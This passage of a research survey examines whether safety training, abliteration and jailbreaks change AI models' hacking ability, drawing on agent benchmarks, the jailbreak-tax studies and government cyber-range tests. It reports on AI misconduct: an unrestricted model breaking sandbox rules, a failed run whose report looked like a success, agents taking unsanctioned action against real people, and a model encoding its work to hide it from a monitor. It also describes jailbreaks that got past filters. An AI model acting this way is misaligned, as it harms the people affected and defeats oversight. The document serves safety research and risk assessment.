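An earlier comparison of versions of the controlling software supports this. The strict version accepted only correctly formatted commands, and with it the official Gemma 31B failed at tool use in all 50 runs, while the unrestricted model failed in one. A more forgiving version fixed the formatting failures, partly by opening a relevant file when a model kept listing the folder's contents. The official model still had no successes, while the unrestricted model went from 5 to 10. Whatever made the unrestricted model better at following the format may also have helped it with the rest of the work.

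### Four conditions for blaming safety training

David and Gervais would attribute a gap in security work to safety training only if four conditions all held.

| Condition | Result for the Gemma models |
|---|---|
| The unrestricted version completes more security tasks | Met |
| The official version refuses more, holds back more actions or omits more security-specific steps | No refusals or held-back actions in the 31B runs |
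| The official version loses ground at necessary security steps, not through general problems with planning or tools | Unclear |
| Ordinary coding shows no comparable gap | Failed |

Qwen and Llama fail the first condition because their unrestricted versions completed fewer tasks. David and Gervais report that Gemma fails the last condition, which is enough to rule out the explanation.

The second condition, which allows for omissions in place of refusals, also looks doubtful. The official Gemma models did leave out details that the task required, but they did the same in ordinary coding, where the 31B model scored 2.33 for evidence, compared with 4.27 for the unrestricted version. It is therefore hard to call the omissions specific to security.

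The third condition depends on labels for where each run went wrong, and these are unreliable. Two AI reviewers labelled a sample of 120 runs without seeing the original labels. One matched the originals only 37% of the time, and the other only 47%. Agreement was much higher on whether a run had succeeded and whether the model had refused.

### Prompts didn't help either

The official Gemma 31B was tested with two extra prompts. A statement that the work was authorized produced no successes in 150 runs, and a jailbreak produced one, the same number as the ordinary prompt.

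David and Gervais also tried three other wordings of the authorization statement on a subset of ten tasks. None produced a success in 50 runs. The unrestricted version succeeded in 10 of its 50 runs on the same subset, so at least some of the tasks were solvable.

These results don't show that authorization prompts are useless in general, because this model wasn't refusing in the first place.

### The tasks that no Gemma model finished

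No version of either Gemma model, under any prompt, succeeded in any of its 30 runs at triggering a flaw or its 30 runs at verifying a patch. The unrestricted 31B model's 21 successes therefore all came from its other 90 runs, where it succeeded 23% of the time.

The unrestricted models improved at finding flaws, checking whether they were reachable and writing reports. David and Gervais had expected the largest gains in building something, checking reachability and validating results, because refusal training tends to discourage these steps. In one failed run, the unrestricted 31B model wrote a convincing account of a flaw, with the correct file and function, but never produced the executable check that the task required, so someone who read only the report could have thought the run had succeeded.

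The smaller unrestricted Gemma also broke the test's rules at least once in 5.3% of its runs, while the official version never did. The rules prohibited attempts to leave the test environment or contact outside systems, and reports that gave away reusable attack instructions. Neither version of the 31B model broke these rules, so removing refusals doesn't always have this effect.

### Patches that compile and patches that work

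Repairing a flaw is defensive work, but it requires many of the same skills as exploiting one. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared official and abliterated versions of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B on several kinds of vulnerability analysis. The repair test included only Gemma. Each version had to fix 59 real flaws in Java programs, with each fix requested in three wordings, for a total of 177 tasks.

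| Stage reached | Official Gemma | Abliterated Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained a usable patch | 53 (29.9%) | 120 (67.8%) |
| Patch could be applied to the code | 44 (24.9%) | 115 (65.0%) |
| Patched program compiled | 16 (9.0%) | 58 (32.8%) |
| Patch blocked the known attack | 3 (1.7%) | 12 (6.8%) |
| Patched program passed the full tests | 2 (1.1%) | 6 (3.4%) |

The abliterated model produced more than three times as many patches that compiled as the official model did, but a patch that compiles can still leave the flaw open or break something else. Only six of the abliterated model's patches passed the full tests, compared with two of the official model's. With so few successes, the difference could be due to chance.

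Once a patch compiled, the abliterated version had no visible advantage. About 10% of its compiled patches passed the full tests, compared with about 13% of the official version's. The abliterated version finished more repairs because it produced more patches that compiled.

The wording of the request explains most of the gap. The first wording was a request for an ordinary code review, the second described an authorized internal security review, and the third used security terms such as "exploitability". The official model gave 32 usable patches under the first wording, 13 under the second and 8 under the third. The abliterated model gave 40 under the first and 80 under the other two combined. Five of the abliterated model's six successful repairs came from the two wordings that mentioned security, while the official model had no successful repairs under either.

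This is better evidence than the Gemma result in the agent study that safety training can hinder security work. The flaws were the same each time, so a lack of skill can't explain why the official model stopped producing usable patches when the wording changed. But the count of unusable answers includes both refusals and answers in the wrong format, so it isn't clear how often the model refused. Prompts that said the review was authorized also got fewer usable patches, which resembles what Campbell and colleagues found with student defenders.

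With neutral wording, the official model finished slightly more repairs in all three programming languages that the researchers tried.

| Repairs that passed the final test, neutral wording | Official Gemma | Abliterated Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Java, 59 flaws | 2 | 1 |
| Python, 71 flaws | 6 | 5 |
| C and C++, 65 flaws | 7 | 4 |

These differences are small, and the final test differed between languages. Still, a defender with only the official model would have gotten better results by asking for a code review than by explaining that the work was authorized security testing.

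Qwen took part in an easier test, in which the models had to point to the vulnerable line of code. The official version's first guess was right 4.1% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the abliterated version. Gemma's accuracy rose from 9.0% to 10.1%. In a related test, the official Qwen gave a usable answer 99.3% of the time, so refusals can't explain its lower score.

### Larger models and real exploits

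In November 2026, Zabihi and Pelaseyed tested newer and larger models on harder work. They used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and a third-party abliterated version of each. In CVE-Bench, one of their two benchmarks, an agent has to exploit real flaws in web applications. In the other, CyberGym, it has to produce an input that triggers a real flaw, which is close to the task the Gemma models never completed.

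| Model and benchmark | Tasks | Solved: official | Solved: abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench | 78 | 17 | 14 |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym | 120 | 17 | 19 |
| GLM, CVE-Bench | 78 | 23 | 23 |
| GLM, CyberGym | 120 | 22 | 36 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons, and it barely is. If one of the 20 tasks that only the abliterated GLM solved had been a tie, the result would have missed the usual threshold.

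Runs by outside providers reversed this result. The official GLM solved 69 of the same 120 tasks, and the abliterated one solved 56. The official model's score rose from 22 to 69 between the two set-ups, though the models may not have been identical and the providers' agent software allowed three attempts at an answer. That increase is still far larger than the difference between the official and abliterated versions in either set-up, so a security team would probably gain more from better agent software than from an abliterated model.

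Refusals don't seem to explain the extra successes either. In 41 cases across all the researchers' comparisons, the official model failed and the abliterated one succeeded. An AI reviewer found no refusals in the official model's logs for these cases, and 18 of the runs had reached their step limit. However, the reviewer read only excerpts, so it could have missed some refusals.

GLM-5.3-Flash may also have refused few tasks before abliteration. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a related model, refused none of the offensive security tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. If GLM-5.3-Flash behaves similarly, abliteration would have little effect on how many tasks it attempts.

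Telling the models in the prompt that the work was authorized and took place in an isolated test environment had no clear effect. The official DeepSeek model rose from 17 to 24 successes on CVE-Bench, but the uncertainty range for the change included a small loss. Both versions of GLM fell from 23 to 21.

### What can small models show about frontier systems?

The Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in these studies are small enough for researchers to run and modify themselves. David and Gervais, like Li and colleagues, also used compressed copies of Gemma, which take less memory. According to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, such copies run on consumer graphics cards. Compression may lower a model's scores, so they can understate what the full model can do. The comparison within each pair can still be fair if both versions are compressed in the same way.

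Results from small models are enough to disprove the claim that removing refusals always makes a better security agent. They also show that a low refusal rate doesn't predict completed work, since the official Gemma 31B never refused but completed almost no work.

These results can't show how much ability a frontier model's refusals hide. Abliteration revealed hidden ability in the largest model Carleo and colleagues tested, but not in the smallest, which mostly couldn't do the task. Gemma's scores of zero at triggering flaws are similar to the smallest model's result. A frontier model that can already do this work but refuses to could gain far more from losing its refusals.

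The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it had tested for security work, was 4 to 7 months behind frontier models. A compressed 31-billion-parameter model, or a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, is presumably much further behind.

Hosted frontier models also have filters outside the weights, and none of these experiments included one. Removing a refusal direction from Gemma therefore doesn't test what happens when a provider switches off such a filter. Developers can measure that directly by running their own strongest models with the safeguards off.

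## Do jailbreaks make a model's answers worse?

A jailbreak leaves the weights alone, but it can still cost some ability. The model has to find the request inside a story, a cipher or a page of instructions, and it may answer worse than it would have answered the plain question. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (accuracy without refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without refusals

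If a model without refusals answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, and the jailbroken model gets 60% right, the tax is (80 − 60)/80 = 25%.

The 60% covers only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. A jailbreak that gets past the refusal on only one request in ten can therefore have a tax of zero, if those answers are as accurate as the baseline. The 80% covers all the questions, so if a jailbreak mostly works on the easier ones, the tax will look smaller than it is.

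### Making models refuse arithmetic

The formula requires a known right answer and a version of the same model that doesn't refuse, and researchers often have neither for dangerous requests. Nikolić and colleagues got both by making models refuse harmless questions. They used 1,000 grade-school maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions and a set of competition maths problems. The unmodified model's score on these was the baseline.

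The researchers made models refuse in three ways. They gave some models a system prompt with instructions to refuse questions on the subject, and fine-tuned others on examples of refusal. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded the maths problems to be about things like bombs or drug trafficking. It refused 92.8% of them. Odd vocabulary might cause mistakes by itself, so the baseline for this third method used harmless rewordings about things like unicorns and magic potions.

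The researchers then tried eight jailbreaks, whose effects on accuracy varied widely. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt using tactics such as fictional scenarios, roleplay and emotional appeals, caused the largest drop. It cut the maths accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 91%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, barely reduced the same model's accuracy, and so did fine-tuning it to stop refusing.

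The 91% loss comes from a model that refused only because of its system prompt. In the test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only one that used a model's real safety training, the largest loss was 26%. PAIR's rewriting model had instructions not to change the question. If it sometimes did, the target model was solving a different problem, and part of the loss came from that change rather than from getting past a refusal.

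The biology and maths figures also can't be compared directly, because the biology questions have four options and guessing gives 25%. Llama 3.1 70B started at 79.2% in biology, so even a jailbreak that reduced it to guessing would have a tax of only about 68%.

A jailbreak's success rate had no clear link to how much it reduced the model's accuracy. Two of the attacks got the 70B model to answer maths questions about equally often, but one reduced its accuracy much more than the other. Most jailbreak research reports only the success rate, which is therefore a poor guide to whether the answers are useful. In one case, a model worked through a reworded problem about drug shipments in detail, but miscounted the raises in an intermediate step and answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. A test that checked only for refusals would have counted this as a complete success.

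Nikolić and colleagues could largely rule out the added refusals as the cause of the worse answers, because some jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the models' original accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B also scored as well on social science and humanities after learning to refuse maths (84.6%) as before (83.6%).

### Newer models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similarly high jailbreak taxes for most attacks. A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues, who all work for Claude's maker, Anthropic, got a different result from five Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026).

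The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks, most from bug bounty participants and expert testers who had been attacking real safeguards. Nineteen hide the request in a cipher, and the rest use methods such as roleplay and fake instructions. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The table averages the results over the five benchmarks.

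| Model | Accuracy without jailbreak | Accuracy when jailbroken | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking still beat ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. An attacker would get better answers by jailbreaking the stronger model than by asking the weaker one directly, even if the weaker one never refused.

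The 7.7% is an average of very different losses. Opus 4.6 lost nothing on a benchmark about laboratory protocols but fell from 97.0% to 73.2% on one about cloning DNA. The baseline scores on the cloning benchmark all match a whole number of correct answers out of 33, so each question is probably worth about three points.

Much of the improvement comes from better decoding. Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, and in transcripts from three of the models, answers were more often correct when the model decoded the prompt successfully. Plain-language jailbreaks already did little harm to Sonnet 4's answers. Jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt also tended to make answers worse.

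This may explain why the two studies disagree about stronger models. The 28 jailbreaks put each question into a fixed template or cipher, which preserves all the information for a model that can recover it. PAIR rewrites the prompt and can lose details that even a stronger model can't recover. The studies also tested models from different generations, and none of the Llama models could think at length before answering.

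The two studies also count refusals differently. Zhu and colleagues divided correct answers by all the questions, so if a suspicious-looking template made a model refuse a harmless question, the refusal presumably counted as a wrong answer. If this happened often, the drops in accuracy they report overstate how much the jailbreaks worsened the model's answers.

### Why a safety case shouldn't rely on the tax

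A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. It could include the claim that anyone who gets past the safeguards will receive answers too poor to be dangerous. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on this claim for frontier models, partly because the loss in answer quality from jailbreaking is shrinking and partly because of one attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

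This attack uses an automated search to find text that makes a provider's filters misclassify a request. The researchers tested it with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that had Anthropic's filters, and 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past the filters. With the attack, these models lost less than 5% of their accuracy on the harmless benchmarks, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 2%. Versions that worked better against the filters didn't reduce accuracy any further.

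An attacker can choose the jailbreak, so the best one available matters more than the average over all 28. Most of the 28 almost never got past the filters, so their effect on accuracy is fairly irrelevant to anyone attacking these models. Some of the others made the answers much less accurate. One elaborate cipher often evaded the filters but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. A prompt that posed as a government biosecurity drill did better, evading the filters 84% of the time on two of the models while reducing their accuracy by 10% to 14%.

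The drop in answer quality after a jailbreak sometimes protects against misuse, but a developer can't assume it will. Zhu and colleagues recommend that risk assessments count degraded answers as a safeguard only if someone has tested the particular model, jailbreak and task.

### Does this carry over to hacking?

Neither study measured security work, and no one seems to have repeated either experiment on security tasks yet. David and Gervais gave the official Gemma 31B a jailbreak prompt in their agent study, but the model completed only one task in 150 runs with or without the prompt, which is too few to show whether the prompt made it worse.

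Hacking usually takes many steps, so results from agents are probably more relevant than results from multiple-choice questions, but the agent results conflict. *AgentHarm* (2024) reports almost no loss of performance from a jailbreak template. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't refuse, it scored 81.9% on harmful tasks under the template, compared with 82% on harmless ones. GPT-4o scored 84.2% and 89.9%, which would be a relative loss of about 6%. But the harmful and harmless tasks weren't identical, a language model graded part of the work, and the result covers only one jailbreak.

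Zhu and colleagues found a much larger drop in a preliminary test on 30 biology research tasks. They used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusals shouldn't have affected the scores much. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the benchmark questions. One simple cipher lowered it by only 1.7%, while a jailbreak built on a long series of examples lowered it by 75.6%.

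Part of this loss comes from hiding the work from a monitor. By default, the agent decoded the request once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could have read. The researchers told it to keep using the cipher throughout, but it only partly followed this instruction. An attacker who faced no monitor wouldn't need to do this, and a skilled one might find a way that reduces performance less. But the four jailbreaks without ciphers also caused double-digit losses. Boundary Point Jailbreaking did far worse here than on the benchmarks, apparently because its text interfered with the task instructions. The 40% figure suggests that multi-step work can suffer more, but it isn't an estimate for hacking.

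Even if jailbreaks worsen hacking answers by a similar amount, the drop in quality may matter less. An attacker can often run an exploit and see within minutes whether it works, while someone with a bad answer to a biology question might not find out until an experiment fails. If a jailbreak lowers the chance of a working exploit from 80% to 60% per attempt, two independent attempts give an 84% chance (1 − 0.4 × 0.4) that at least one works, which is higher than the original 80%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model may fail at the same flaw every time, and some failed attacks alert the defender. But when an attacker can test exploits privately, a moderate drop in quality mostly means making more attempts.

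Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks gives a lower score for "capability gain" if only some of the outputs work and an expert has to pick them out. The score also depends on what attackers can already do with other tools. The final rating can still go up if an unreliable jailbreak produces a single very dangerous result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

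### The safety gap grows with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues score a model by multiplying its compliance rate by its accuracy. The safety gap is the difference in this score between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. They measure accuracy on harmless questions, so they in effect assume a tax of zero. A model with 95% compliance and 80% accuracy scores 0.76, but a tax of 25% would reduce its accuracy to 60% and its score to 0.57.

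They measured compliance in security with 516 questions that a language model wrote about carrying out cyberattacks. They measured accuracy with the security part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test that also supplied the biology questions in both jailbreak studies. The gaps below are calculated from their rounded figures for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The fine-tuned versions were trained on 51 harmful examples.

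| Model | Accuracy as released | Complied: as released | Complied: abliterated | Gap: abliterated | Gap: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 3% | 71% | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40% | 3% | 90% | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 1% | 98% | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 19% | 99% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% | 12% | 100% | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 5% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.51 |
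| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 34% | 73% | Not tested | Not tested | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 41% | 58% | 97% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53% | 21% | 100% | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 61% | 21% | 100% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63% | 21% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The score gap between released models and versions without safeguards widens with size in both families, mainly because larger models are more accurate. A released model that refuses nearly everything scores close to zero, however accurate its answers would be. Once it complies with nearly everything, its score is roughly its accuracy. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy.

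Knowledge is only part of the reason. Abliteration worked less well on the smallest Llama, which complied with only 71% of the requests afterward. The smallest Qwen models rarely refused even before abliteration, and most of the jump between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters comes from the larger model refusing more as released.

The trend also has exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B has about the same gap as Llama 3.1 8B, because it complied with 19% of the requests before anyone changed it. Dombrowski and colleagues left it out of their charts, saying it overlapped with Llama 3.3 70B. Among the Qwen models, the gap barely changes from 32 to 72 billion parameters.

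A model with no security knowledge that complied with every request would score 25% by guessing. The smallest Llama's 36% is only 11 points above chance, while the largest model's 62% is 37 points above it. Knowledge therefore grows more steeply with size than the raw scores do.

The questions still test only knowledge. One sample question is about why a Windows account might have a particular kind of password hash, and none of these models had to find a flaw or run an exploit. The table is decent evidence that refusals hide more security knowledge in larger models, but it doesn't show how many more attacks those models could complete.

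A small gap isn't necessarily reassuring either, because the model's safeguards may have blocked little to begin with. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits as an agent, and rated its security skills as similar to those of Opus 4.6. Removing its refusals would add little for that kind of work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, can build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, and report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

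## What can models do when developers test them with safeguards off?

Hacking tests score a refusal as a failure, so a safety-tuned model's results are a poor measure of what it can do once someone gets past its refusals. Testers who want to know how much harm a model could do therefore try to measure its ability with the safeguards off.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that many developers of recent open-weight models estimated harm by counting how many unsafe prompts the released model refused. That count doesn't measure what the model can do with safeguards off, and an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

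A developer can test a model without safeguards by training a helpful-only version, which hardly ever refuses, or by switching off the filters around the model, which is easier but leaves the trained refusals in place. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that, in tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work as released and 2% without its system-level guardrails. Testers who switched off only those guardrails would have learned very little about what the model can do.

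### Teaching gpt-oss to comply, then to hack

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make it as dangerous as they could, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They removed the model's refusals and trained it for hacking skill, and they reported the two results separately so that readers could tell which change had helped.

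The developers removed refusals using reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that earn a reward. They rewarded answers that complied with unsafe prompts. Refusals of such prompts fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

This did not improve results on the security tests, because the released model had refused none of them. OpenAI's o3, a stronger closed model used for comparison, refused 0.7% of the time. The researchers considered this rare enough to use the ordinary o3 for the security tests, although they used a helpful-only version for biology.

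Researchers trained gpt-oss to hack using 264 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, mostly from high-school and college competitions. The model had a command line with penetration-testing tools and could browse the web, but the researchers blocked pages that contained solutions. They held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. On these, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the score was below o3's.

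The researchers also tested models on five cyber ranges, four easy and one medium, in which the model had to chain steps together across a simulated network. They expected a human professional could solve all five. No model, including o3, solved any of them without hints.

Repeated attempts could make up for some of the missing skill. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75% of professional CTF challenges at least once if it had 367 tries at each. That many attempts may be practical in private, but they would probably attract attention on a live network.

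The hacking training did so little because most of the model's failures had nothing to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, underused hints and gave up on promising approaches too soon. The browser hardly helped, since the model didn't try to use it 74% of the time and found something useful only 4% of the time. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as a general agent, so training on a few hundred CTF challenges added little. If general skill as an agent was the bottleneck, hacking ability should rise as models become better agents, even if nobody trains them to hack.

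This was a serious attempt, but it may have missed some of the model's ability. The training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the agent's tools were basic. The result was also convenient for OpenAI, since it contributed to the decision to release the model.

### Refusals hid more in biology

Gryphon Free Response, one of the biology tests, asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused. After the researchers removed its refusals and trained it on biology with a web browser, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released version could have concluded that the model knew nothing useful about the subject.

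Wallace and colleagues attribute the biology improvements partly to fewer refusals and partly to greater skill, and say that web browsing contributed a lot.

Refusals depend on a request's wording as well as its subject. On the other three of the researchers' own biology tests, which covered tasks such as finding errors in laboratory protocols, gpt-oss refused little. The questions on those tests look harmless, while Gryphon's questions are fairly direct about making a weapon. Refusals of hacking requests also vary with the wording. Testers therefore have to check for refusals on each test rather than assume that a model will answer everything on a given subject.

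### Did refusals lower the ExploitGym scores?

By May 2026, models could do security work well beyond the exercises that gpt-oss had failed. *ExploitGym* consists of 898 tasks built from real software flaws. The agent gets a vulnerable program and an input that triggers the flaw, and has two hours to turn that input into an attack that runs code without permission. It proves success by retrieving a secret string. Most tasks involve ordinary programs, but 185 involve V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 involve the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

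A task counts as solved only if the agent used the flaw it was given. The table also shows how often the agent got the secret string by any route, and how many of the solved tasks it could still solve after the researchers switched on standard software defences.

| Model | Solved | Got the secret by any route | Solved with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
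| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

The researchers accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through programs that switch off the companies' filters for approved security research. Models could still refuse because of their training, and GPT-5.4 did so 36 times and GLM-5.1 did so 23 times.

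Those refusals can't have changed the results much. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of the 862 tasks it didn't refuse, or about 6%. At that rate, it would have solved about two of the 36 it refused. Even if it had solved all 36, its total of 90 would have been well below GPT-5.5's 120. GLM-5.1 would have overtaken three other models if it had solved every task it refused, but at its usual rate it would probably have solved none of them.

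Early stopping is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6 and spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Both Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited, and the researchers didn't count these stops as refusals. Opus 4.7 may have misjudged the flaws, and it also ran at a lower reasoning setting, but safety training could conceivably make a model quicker to give up on an attack.

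The filters made far more difference than the trained refusals. OpenAI's default filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's exploit attempts, and in 88.2% of cases they stopped the model before its first command. In the rest, it took a few steps to look around before the filters stopped it. Filters can therefore completely hide a model's exploit ability from a tester. The researchers used ordinary prompts and didn't try to get around the filters, so the results don't show how well they would hold against a determined attacker.

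The scores could understate or overstate what an attacker could do. Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks when it had six hours instead of two, so the time limit lowered its score. But the main test left out defences that real systems normally have, and switching them on eliminated most of the successes. The lead over GPT-5.5 is also less certain than it looks, because Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions and the two models were much closer when any method of getting the secret counted.

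noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in the original test, though the conditions may have differed. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on another benchmark, ExploitBench, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws from the previous three months. Its perfect score is therefore a poor guide to how well it exploits new flaws. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have learned about some of the older ones in training.

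### A network with no planted way in

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations.

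The institute then built a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. In earlier ranges, the designers had left a weak route for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, so the designers didn't know in advance how a model might get in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

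The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the network without human help in every completed run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

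Twelve successes in a row leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can usually break into this particular network, and for less than a few hours of a professional's time would cost. They don't prove that it would always succeed, because a model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access once someone noticed them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network.

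The head start can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. Thesis9 notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, but the difference between models only months apart is still striking. The Astra models also formed and tested their own hypotheses about the network and built tools as they went, which the institute hadn't seen on its ranges before.

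Other test conditions made the task easier in some ways and harder in others. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer possible ways in. The models also had no internet access, whereas a real attacker could look things up. The institute regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

It also says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's risk framework. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability, but the target's lack of active defenders is an important limitation.

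These results don't show how much the safeguards limit what the models do. Measuring that would require running the same range with the safeguards on, using both ordinary prompts and jailbreaks, and comparing the results.

Cutting off the internet also protected outsiders. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came from an OpenAI evaluation with safeguards off, as Willison explained. That month, agents also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of an AI Security Institute test, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

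### More ability puts more weight on the safeguards

Whether a model refuses to attempt an attack makes little difference if it can't carry the attack out, which was roughly the case for gpt-oss on the 2025 cyber ranges. Refusal matters much more for a model that can break into a hardened network in every run, because anyone who gets past its safeguards may get most of that ability.

OpenAI has tried to strengthen its models' refusals as the models become more capable. According to *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%.

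Whether this outweighs the rise in ability depends on the difficulty of the task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a security testing company that worked with OpenAI, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while Sol solved 34. Suppose that these scores reflect ability alone and, as in the safety-gap calculation, multiply each by the share of jailbreak requests that got through:

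Sol: 0.41 × 34/226 ≈ 0.06

Astra: 0.085 × 86/226 ≈ 0.03

By this crude measure, an attacker would get about half as much help from the newer model as from the older one. But Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, so its product there is zero however weak its refusals are. Astra succeeded in every completed run, so its product is 0.085. For attacks that only the newer model can carry out, its stronger refusals limit a new risk.

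These calculations are only an illustration, because they combine tests that weren't designed to be used together and leave out filters, account checks and the possibility that a jailbreak makes the model worse at hacking. They also treat each request as a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten got through would be 59%, so a refusal rate above 90% is less protective than it sounds if the provider allows unlimited attempts.

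Anyone with a model's weights can remove its trained refusals, so the case for releasing gpt-oss depended on its limited ability and the existence of comparable open models. That case would be much harder to make for an open-weight model with Astra's skills. Wallace and colleagues warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to what is already available, because small increases in ability could still add up to a dangerous level.

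Open-weight models have been catching up in security work. AISI estimates that they lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its 2025 evaluations. It cautions that this doesn't predict whether they will repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, anyone who downloads one will be able to attack a real target with the kind of capabilities developers measure when safeguards are off.

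## What have attackers got from jailbroken and unrestricted models?

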